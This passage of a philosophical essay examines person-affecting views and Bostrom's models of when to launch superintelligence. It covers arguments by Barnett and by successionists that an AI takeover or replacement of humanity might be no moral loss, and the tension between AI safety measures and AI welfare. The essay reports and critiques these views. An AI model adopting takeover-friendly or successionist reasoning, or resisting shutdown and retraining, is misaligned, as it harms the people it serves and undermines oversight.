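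This matters for existential risks that leave people alive, such as a permanent oppressive regime. Within a few generations, no one living under the regime would have existed without it. On the simplest person-affecting view, it therefore harms only the earlier generations, provided the later lives are worth living. This makes it hard to explain why permanent oppression is much worse than a century of it.

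Philosophers have developed several versions of the view, and they disagree about extinction.

- On a narrow version, one outcome is worse than another only if some particular person is worse off in it than she would otherwise have been. If everyone now alive lived a full life and nobody came after them, nothing bad would have happened, unless the living minded.
- Parfit also described a wide version, on which coming into existence can benefit a person even though never existing would not have harmed her. This deals with the non-identity problem, because the people born under the careful policy gain more from existing than the people born under the wasteful one. But anyone who adds up these benefits must say that extinction forgoes all of them, which is close to the total view. (Christopher Meacham's version instead pairs people in one outcome with counterparts in the other. It can condemn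 the wasteful policy without implying that extinction deprives future people of anything.)
- On an asymmetric version, creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Narveson accepted something like this, since a miserable child would have a complaint, and many people find it obvious. Over a long future it has a startling consequence. Some lives will be wretched, and if happy lives can't count on the other side, a painless end to humanity would be an improvement. Some defenders avoid this by letting happy lives cancel out miserable ones without ever adding anything beyond that.

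Bostrom's paper uses a narrow version. He counts only people alive now, and he mostly counts only how long and how well they live.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares developing AI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill her, but if it works she gets many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. A healthy person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but the patient has no safe alternative, and neither does humanity, since about 170,000 people die every day.

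His simplest model compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

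(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest tolerable risk would be 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the highest tolerable risk would rise to 67 per cent.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. At that risk, launching now gives an expected 700 years of life if success means 1,400 years, and 30 if success means 60. So two people could share Irving's estimate and a person-affecting view, yet reach opposite conclusions about launching now because they disagree about how much medicine would extend life.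 Nobody has data on how long people would live with the help of superintelligence. Bostrom says he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

In this model, x is the chance of extinction. A misaligned superintelligence might take over without killing everyone, so Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, perhaps as high as 100 per cent, if life under such a system would be worth living.

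### How long should people wait?

Nobody really has to choose between now and never. A patient can postpone an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom's timing model represents this choice with four quantities:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400
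- p₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- r, the rate at which safety work lowers that chance.

If people launch after t years, their expected remaining years of life are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

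t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or at zero if this comes out negative. In other words, people should wait as long as another year removes more risk from the launch than it adds through ordinary deaths, and they should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with the initial risk across the top. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows how much risk remains when waiting stops being worthwhile. The yearly fall in risk is proportional, so a 10 per cent fall takes a 20 per cent risk down to 18 per cent.

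| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because fast work is soon finished and very slow work barely reduces the risk while people die waiting. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but real.

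How long to wait depends heavily on the moral premise. On the total view, ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less because other people will be born, and the main reason not to wait is the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is below 1 per cent. Bostrom's figure for existing people is eight months.

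### What a year's delay costs

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. If a successful AI launch would have saved them, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost during the wait. By this rough rule, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, but not if it cut it only to 9.5.

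This rule is more favourable to waiting than Bostrom's model, in which 2.5 per cent of people die each year. He gets that figure by assuming that people have an average of 40 years left and that everyone faces the same constant risk of death. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged and very unlikely to die in the next few years. The model therefore overestimates deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three.

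Putting 0.75 per cent into his formula instead of 2.5 raises the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years, and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6. The correct wait would be slightly shorter than eleven years, since the death rate of today's population rises as it ages. That is a big change from correcting one simplification, and it stays entirely within the person-affecting view. (Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.)

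### What moves the date

People often care less about benefits that are further in the future. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years about as much as 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest tolerable risk then falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, so someone with Irving's estimate should prefer never launching. If safety work cuts an initial risk of 50 per cent by only 1 per cent a year, discounting raises the best wait from nothing to 29 years. But discounting can also favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner.

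Bostrom then adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. He assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the last, and bases the size of this effect on studies in health economics. On his middle setting, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. If the discount rate stays at 3 per cent, life after the launch is twice as good, and an initial risk of 20 per cent falls by 10 per cent a year, adding risk aversion raises the best wait from zero to about a year.

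That is fairly mild caution. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin flip if winning gave her a little over two and a half times her remaining years. Many people would refuse even that, and they should want a longer wait than his tables show.

Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, and many of them will die before the odds improve. The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70, so that dying young is a tragedy but living to 500 is no great benefit, because the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the frailty and loneliness that now go with old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining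 year of life in exchange for excellent health.

His most elaborate models separate the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. He suggests that safety researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to study. He assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the following year, and slowly after that. If the system is five years away, the best pause is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50 per cent risk.

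If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, in both cases they should build it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on the burst of safety progress that he assumes, and on someone being able and willing to stop at the crucial moment. It also leaves a lot of danger, since a 50 per cent risk would still be about 26 per cent after 1.3 years of progress at the rates he assumes.

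In another version, people test the system during the pause, then launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

Safety research remains just as valuable to people alive today. If a good launch means 1,400 years of life, cutting the risk by one percentage point gives everyone another 14 years on average. The person-affecting view changes how long a delay people should accept for the sake of safety. The extra centuries also don't automatically favour AI safety over health programmes, because a child saved from malaria this year might also live to see them.

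### Jones on growth and survival

The economist Chad Jones asked a similar question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, and a utilitarian planner chooses how long to keep using it. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and that the planner should accept a much larger total risk if AI also lowers death rates.

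An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year at someone's present income is worth six units of well-being to her, and no amount of money could raise that above seven. Then she should accept at most a one in seven chance of death, even for limitless wealth. But if AI would permanently halve her yearly risk of dying, it would double her remaining life expectancy, and she should accept a risk of up to one in two. She should accept more risk for longer life because money runs into diminishing returns much sooner than healthy years do.

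In Jones's model, the danger continues for as long as people use the technology, so they can take some of the gains and then stop using it. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes from a single launch, which safety work can make less risky beforehand. In both models, the argument for accepting a high risk depends mainly on the hope of much longer lives, so someone who expects AI to bring riches but no great medical advances should be far more cautious.

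### The 97 per cent bargain

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss AI risk, and replied to some of the criticism there. One reader seized on a footnote which says that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, then, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous. Yet the first seems worse to anybody who cares even slightly about the future, because 3 per cent of humanity could rebuild. (This is close to Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars.)

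Bostrom replied that the model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable on that basis. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are equally good, and that the bargain would give some people vastly longer lives than others.

His point about killing is a good one, but it relies on duties as well as life expectancy, and someone who appeals to duties might also object to gambling with other people's lives. The point about inequality is weaker. The 97 per cent gamble treats everyone alike, because all live or all die, but preferring it for that reason means preferring a 97 per cent chance of no survivors to the certainty of some. The example shows that adding up years of life is a poor guide by itself, even for someone who cares only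 about existing people.

### What do existing people want?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the LessWrong thread that the model leaves out much of what living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. This objection is compatible with the person-affecting view because it appeals to the wishes of living people rather than to future generations. If a woman alive today wants humanity to outlast her, extinction would defeat that wish.

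Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He also thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. In his view, the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off and might never write.

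That postpones the most important part of the objection, because even a weak wish for humanity to continue makes a large difference. Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. When an initial risk of 20 per cent falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

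How much people care about the distant future is disputed. Bostrom argued that governments mostly act for their present citizens, spending much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on current needs and leaving debts to later generations. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He was confident that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily.

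Both descriptions fit the surveys of Americans, most of whom call extinction bad but rank preventing it below healthcare and education. If so, the reader's 10 per cent may be closer to the truth than zero, but nobody seems to have asked people how many years they would give up.

### Whose life expectancy?

An average also hides conflicts between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a year. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in that year. For her, a delay might have to cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points to be worth it. Bostrom accepts that the best date differs between them. Any single date is therefore a compromise between people who can wait and people who can't.

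The young might also live much longer without superintelligence if researchers find other treatments for ageing. A commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that the paper never estimates how likely this is, though it does cover what would follow. In one scenario, the system is five years away and a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk. If ordinary death rates fall to the post-launch level once the system exists, the best pause in that scenario rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. Someone who expects a breakthrough in the next 20 years should conclude that delay does much less harm than his main tables imply.

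The model also assumes that everyone would get the longer lives. If only 3,000 billionaires got them, the average gain across humanity would be about four hours. Another assumption is that death is the worst possible outcome. Several commenters worried that a few powerful people might control the AI and force everyone else into servitude, which could be worse than extinction for those forced to serve.

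### Can a partial view guide policy?

In the paper, Bostrom deliberately leaves out the impersonal perspective, on which possible future generations count. He also leaves out considerations he calls arcane, including digital minds with moral status, aliens, trade between superintelligences, infinite ethics and the idea that people are living in a simulation. He thinks these are important but would obscure simpler points. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

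Habryka objected in the LessWrong thread that the paper is bound to conclude that people should gamble if it assumes that only the present generation counts and that only AI can make it live for centuries. Earlier generations could have reasoned the same way, and we are glad that none of them took such a gamble. In Bostrom's simplest model, a generation with a one in 100 chance of gaining 1,400 years should have accepted up to a 34 per cent risk of extinction for that chance.

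A defender of the view can reply that our gladness is irrelevant, since we would have had no complaint if we had never existed. The dispute about person-affecting views is almost entirely about whether this reply is convincing.

Bostrom told Kulveit that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one voice in a "moral parliament" where different theories have a share of the votes. He compared the paper to his earlier ones on the impersonal perspective, and said that working out what follows from a single position is normal in philosophy.

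The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a deniability clause. In his opinion, Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for a future that may never come. Häggström has a point about the presentation, because Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition in both the abstract and the conclusion, without adding that the comparison holds only if future generations don't count. Readers could easily mistake a conditional result for a recommendation. The result still deserves attention, since plenty of people care mainly about those now alive, and delay has real downsides for them.

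Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people would choose. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject even 1 per cent and find the question absurd. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

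## Would it be a moral loss if AI replaced humanity?

If we count future generations, the number of lives at stake could be astronomical, but the largest estimates depend on including minds that run on computers. An AI that took over the world might create such minds itself. People who cite those estimates as a reason to prevent a takeover therefore have to explain why the minds an AI created would be worth less than the ones humans would create.

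### The asteroid and the takeover

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster and entrepreneur, raised this objection on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. He describes a "standard case" for delaying AI that he often hears there. It starts from Bostrom's claim that a small cut in existential risk is worth a very long delay, and adds that slowing AI development would give researchers time to make AI safer. On this view, people should accept the delay even if those now alive lose decades of medical progress.

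Barnett thinks the standard case treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation afterwards, but AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could still build one and spread it across the galaxies. Utilitarians count well-being wherever it occurs, so they can't simply assume this future would be worth much less than a human one. He suspects many people who make the standard case are really relying on a preference for the human species.

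Barnett also compares an AI takeover to one generation replacing another. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and people with somewhat different values will then run the world. He thinks it is far from obvious that AI successors would be much worse than human ones.

He does not think it would be fine if everyone died. He calls that a devastating tragedy, but he measures it by the eight billion people who would lose their lives and not by the whole future of the universe. Those eight billion also stand to gain from faster medical progress. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk from AI from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which saves about 80 million expected lives. About 680 million people die during the pause, and he assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. (He took up the case for accelerating AI again in January 2026.)

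The argument therefore has two steps. If the far future would be about equally good under humans or AIs, it drops out of the comparison, and the interests of living people then decide. The second step raises all the questions about death rates and risk that come up on a person-affecting view. The first requires four premises:

- The AIs that take over, or the minds they create, can fare well or badly in a way that matters morally.
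- Their civilisation would be large and would last.
- It would contain about as much well-being, on average, as a civilisation guided by humans.
- It makes no moral difference that the beneficiaries would be AIs.

Barnett's stated thesis is only that people who make the standard case rarely argue against these premises. He accepts that someone could build a utilitarian case for delay by arguing against them. One commenter objected that equal value is itself a strong claim, and that calling doubters speciesist does not shift the burden of proof onto them. That seems right, though the doubters need an argument too.

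The third premise also has to hold with surprising precision. The donor in the earlier example could use her $1 billion either to save 200,000 lives through health programmes or to lower the chance of extinction from AI by one in 100 million, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. The table shows how the value of her gift to AI safety changes with the value of the civilisation that AIs would build.

| Value of the AI civilisation, compared with the human one | Expected gain from the gift, in lives |
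|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 million |
| 50% | 50 million |
| 90% | 10 million |
| 99.8% | 200,000 |
| 101% | a loss of 1 million |

The standard case is hardly weakened if an AI civilisation would have a good deal of value. Even if it would be 90 per cent as valuable as a human one, the gift does fifty times as much good as the health programmes. But if it would be even slightly better than the human one, then by the same calculation preventing a takeover would be an enormous mistake. Anyone who relies on these numbers therefore needs to know which civilisation would be better, and nobody knows their relative value to within one per cent.

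### Would anyone be there to benefit?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with great wealth and advanced technology in which nobody is conscious, and called it a "Disneyland without children." If AIs have no experiences, most theories of well-being imply that a galaxy full of them is worth no more than an empty one.

Barnett considers this unlikely. He expects future AIs to be complex agents that match or exceed the human brain's abilities. Many effective altruists are functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. They can hardly be confident that such agents would lack an inner life. He adds that a being's preferences may matter even if its mental states are unlike ours. The usual warnings about AI also depend on AIs having preferences, so anyone who denies that they will have them has less reason to fear a takeover.

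That last reply conflates preferences that only guide behavior with preferences whose satisfaction matters morally. A chess program pursues victory and can beat any human, but few people think losing is bad for the program. An AI could be dangerous because it pursues goals effectively, whether or not it matters morally that it achieves them.

Specialists are divided on whether AI is or will be conscious. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* cites expert estimates of at least a 4.5 per cent chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and a 50 per cent chance that it will exist by 2050. Given those figures, it would be reckless to assume that an AI civilisation would not be conscious, or to risk the future on the assumption that it would be.

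Surveys of effective altruists give some idea of whether Barnett is right about his audience. In the 2022 *EA Survey*, 27 per cent of respondents agreed that most of the expected value of the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, while 43 per cent disagreed. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss found that average agreement had risen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The answers clustered at "strongly disagree" and at the neutral midpoint.

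People who give AI risk a higher priority are also more likely to agree with the statement. In figures the survey team posted in reply to Barnett, 37 per cent of those who called AI risk a top priority agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. This counts somewhat against the charge of speciesism, because many of the people most worried about AI apparently expect most future value to be digital and still want to prevent a takeover.

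That is consistent, because a future guided by humans could also be full of digital minds. *Digital minds are most of what matters* estimates that civilisation could reach between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and argues that nearly all the beings who settle them will be digital, since biological beings are poorly suited to interstellar travel. Their designers could also give them far richer experiences than ours. If so, most well-being will be digital whether humans or AIs are in charge. A takeover changes who decides which minds to create and how to treat them, and MacAskill also thinks the main thing at stake is who guides the future.

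### What would AIs do with the future?

Several commenters told Barnett that AIs probably won't care about what humans care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by our standards. He asked whose standards those are, since people disagree deeply with one another, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. He also expects real AIs to be nothing like random minds, because humans train them, largely on human writing. A commenter answered that the next generation of humans will share our genes as well as our culture, so they are much more likely to share our values.

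How much this matters depends on what makes a life go well. A civilisation of AIs might want only to build ever larger telescopes, and succeed. If well-being consists in getting what you want, these AIs are doing very well. If it consists in pleasure, they are doing well only if they enjoy it. If it also requires love, friendship and play, they may be missing nearly everything that makes a life go well. Barnett leans towards the first theory, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than it would be on either of the others.

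He also argues that an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than a human one, and since there is little evidence either way, he thinks people should suspend judgement rather than treat the human future as better by default. But being unsure about two futures does not make their expected values equal. If there were a 50 per cent chance that the AIs would have no experiences at all, their civilisation would have to be worth twice as much as ours in the cases where they do have experiences for the two to have equal expected value. The greater capacities of digital minds can't make up the difference, since humans could create such minds too.

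An AI future might be better than a human one because AIs make better choices. For a hedonist, what matters most is whether anyone deliberately uses resources to make others happy, because doing so could produce far more well-being than arises as a by-product of other projects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that aiming at well-being produces a thousand times more of it from the same resources. If humans devote 1 per cent of the future's resources to this and AIs devote none, the human future contains about 11 times as much well-being. If AIs instead devote 2 per cent, their future contains nearly twice as much well-being as ours.

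Humans have a mixed record of treating other minds well. Some people give generously to strangers, and most people pay for factory farming. We have less evidence about AIs, but a takeover would itself be evidence about the AIs that carried it out. They would have killed or overpowered billions of sentient beings who wanted to be left alone, which suggests they would treat other minds badly, whatever the average AI is like. This seems to me the best reason an impartial person has to expect a takeover to make the future worse.

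Another commenter asked why someone with Barnett's impartial outlook wouldn't still want a pause to learn how to build AIs that are sociable, honest and good at keeping the peace. Barnett replied that people might use the time to entrench the status quo, that delay would lead to deaths, and that enforcing a pause would take a lot of surveillance and coercion. He conceded that a short pause might bring some benefits if people were sure to use it well and it had no other downsides.

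Those replies are about whether a pause would work, and they do little to weaken the case for safety research. If AIs are going to inherit the universe, what they are like matters enormously. Someone who accepts all four of Barnett's premises about the average AI successor could still fund work to make the actual successors kinder.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes replacement on different grounds. She agrees that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family, and would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She objects to successionists because they tell people to welcome this kind of replacement.

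She could accept descendants very different from us, just as we differ from our ape ancestors, if each generation grows out of the last and endorses the next. She contrasts this with a troop of chimpanzees that farms llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees have no reason to be pleased about this, even though the llamas may well be better creatures.

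A commenter pointed out that he also has an inborn desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. An instinct isn't justified just because we have it, so those who defend an instinctive concern for our species have to explain why it deserves more respect. Barnett compares this concern to a nationalism that values the nation above the people who live in it.

Barnett tests the idea with two scenarios. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of humans replaces them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right, but that choice shows only that they care about other things more than the survival of the species. In a fairer test, everyone would get the same hundred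 good years in both scenarios, and only the heirs would differ. Many people would then prefer human heirs, which is the preference Panickssery defends.

Whether loyalty to humanity is a prejudice depends partly on what it permits. Most people think a mother may spend her savings on her own child instead of a stranger's, but may not injure the stranger's child to help her own. By the same reasoning, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to build our replacements and resisting any that tried to take over, but not cruelty to AIs that already exist.

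This doesn't fully answer the comparison with racism, since we would object to somebody who merely hoped that her own race would inherit the Earth. Defenders of species loyalty need to show a relevant difference between race and species. The most promising one came from a commenter who argued that people alive today have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to the next few. He thought these ties weaken with distance, and they do seem too weak to cover people a million years from now.

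Loyalty to the species, like Adams's loyalty to the shared project of human history, doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. It can be a good reason to oppose replacement, but it has to be weighed like any other reason, including against concern for people who are sick or poor now. AIs could also invoke loyalty to their own kind, so the principle can't settle who should have the future if both humans and AIs want it.

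### People who would welcome it

Barnett says he does not want AIs to replace anyone by force. Successionists hold that replacement would be acceptable or good. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay that opposes the view, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name and distinguishes two levels. Control successionists want AIs to steer the future in place of humans. Experiential successionists think that a world of AIs with no humans or other organic life could be better than ours. Someone who expects people to live well under AI rule might accept the first view and reject the second.

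The roboticist Hans Moravec presented an influential early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes as we faded away.

The philosopher Derek Shiller turned this picture into a moral argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that if people can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, they have a strong reason to. He then supposes that people will one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including a capacity for much better lives. Since the planet's resources are limited, he concludes that people should engineer their own extinction and leave those resources to the artificial beings.

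Each step is plausible if the Earth is all there is. But if civilisation could reach 10²¹ stars, letting humans keep this one would reduce the AIs' share by about one part in 10²¹. A strict maximiser would still want that fraction, but anyone who gives even slight weight to human wishes should prefer coexistence. The same arithmetic is also a problem for the standard case, because it implies that if AIs would fill the rest of the universe with good lives, human survival on one planet adds almost nothing to total well-being. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that adding up well-being captures everything that matters about extinction.

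Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no single authority acts for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will end up with most of the power. He thinks people can choose to regard these agents as their offspring and take pride in them. Even if all four steps are correct, they only predict that succession will happen, not that it would be good. We try to postpone death even though it is inevitable, and we may have reason to delay succession too.

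The most organised advocate is Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who holds events under the name "Worthy Successor". According to a report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Sigal Samuel attended his symposium in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that may not be the best carrier for it. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he was content for humans not to survive, since AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

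Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. So people may reasonably want to survive, but the AIs would presumably be valuable to themselves too. *Alignment and succession* tells a story about someone who offers to replace a living forest with plastic plants that are greener and more plant-like on every measure. Nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, so a replacement that scores higher on any list may still lack something important. A reader responded by describing a forest that really would be better, with enormous climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no ticks. The story is a good warning against trusting a simple measure of value, but it doesn't show that no replacement could be better.

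The number of people who hold such views is hard to estimate. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says that they are few but hold very influential positions. It also reports that at a party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, though the remark could also mean that humans and AIs should go to the stars together.

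Other people expect humans to survive and want AI to rule them. Williams (2026) calls this handoverism in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, and disputes the claim by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that neither he nor his company supports it. Williams cites an informal estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handoverism. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote *Handing over humanity* (2026). She describes an employee of a large AI company whose view is closer to resignation than to successionism. He regarded permanent rule by a benevolent AI as unavoidable and much better than everyone dying, but not as his preferred outcome.

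Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out a larger group, the many technologists who reject AI successors but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of the technologists themselves. Panickssery would presumably mind this much less than Torres does if each generation could choose freely.

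In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that people who build AI while fearing that it may end humanity are under strain, and so are drawn to stories in which they are heroes and the future turns out well. Successionism is one such story, though he notes that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" is a more common one. His account may explain why successionism spreads in AI companies, but it doesn't show whether it is true. Advocates of safety work inside those companies should be equally suspicious of the story that suits them.

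### Consideration without replacement

Someone can believe both that AIs might have interests that matter morally and that humanity ought to survive. We think elephants matter morally, but we don't conclude that they should replace humanity. If AIs do matter morally, though, some of the work that protects humans from them may wrong them.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims discuss this problem in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025). Safety researchers confine AI systems, monitor their internal workings, deceive them about whether they are being tested, retrain them to change their goals and shut them down. Doing the same to a human would raise obvious questions about imprisonment, surveillance, deceit, manipulation and killing. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong, and recommend looking first for measures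 that serve both.

The expected-value reasoning behind the standard case applies here too. Suppose a company puts a million copies of a model through distressing tests and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they can suffer. It should take this as seriously as distressing 10,000 beings that can certainly suffer. The tests might still be justified if they noticeably lower the chance that eight billion people die, but the company would have to weigh the possible suffering against that benefit.

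Some recent work suggests that AI safety and AI welfare conflict less than they seem to. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that states resembling distress or contentment affect how an AI system behaves, whatever its moral status, so safety researchers should measure them for safety reasons. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction. On this account, a system's strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that it has welfare, and researchers who may be dealing with moral patients can favour reversible changes and minimise deletions. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that the tensions are real but calls siding with either humans or AIs a false choice, because many of the best measures would protect both.

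These proposals deal best with the milder cases. Keeping a saved copy of a retrained model is cheap and addresses much of the worry about killing. It does less to address the worry about deception, since a test for bad behaviour often works only if the system doesn't know it is being tested. A system with interests of its own might also object to being used as a tool for its whole existence, even if it is treated kindly.

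A takeover would not necessarily be good for AIs either. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* quotes an interview in which Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about digital minds, argued that a takeover could be even worse for AIs' welfare than human control. An AI that seized power for its own ends might care no more about the other AIs it put to work than about us. People who care about AIs' welfare could then have as much reason as anyone else to prevent a takeover.

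The most direct way to avoid the conflict is not to build systems that might be moral patients until people know how to treat them. This would probably also lower the risk of a takeover, but any company that holds back has to trust its competitors to do the same, and this is no longer possible once such systems exist.

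## Could survival bring more suffering than extinction?

Some people who worry about suffering in AI systems also worry that a civilisation spread through the galaxies could contain vastly more minds than have ever lived, and that even if most were happy, some might suffer terribly. If humanity dies out first, it will never create those minds. People who make the standard case for survival count it as a gain because they expect the good lives to outweigh the miserable ones. Others may disagree because they expect a worse future, or because they deny that one person's happiness makes up for another's agony.

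### Views that put suffering first

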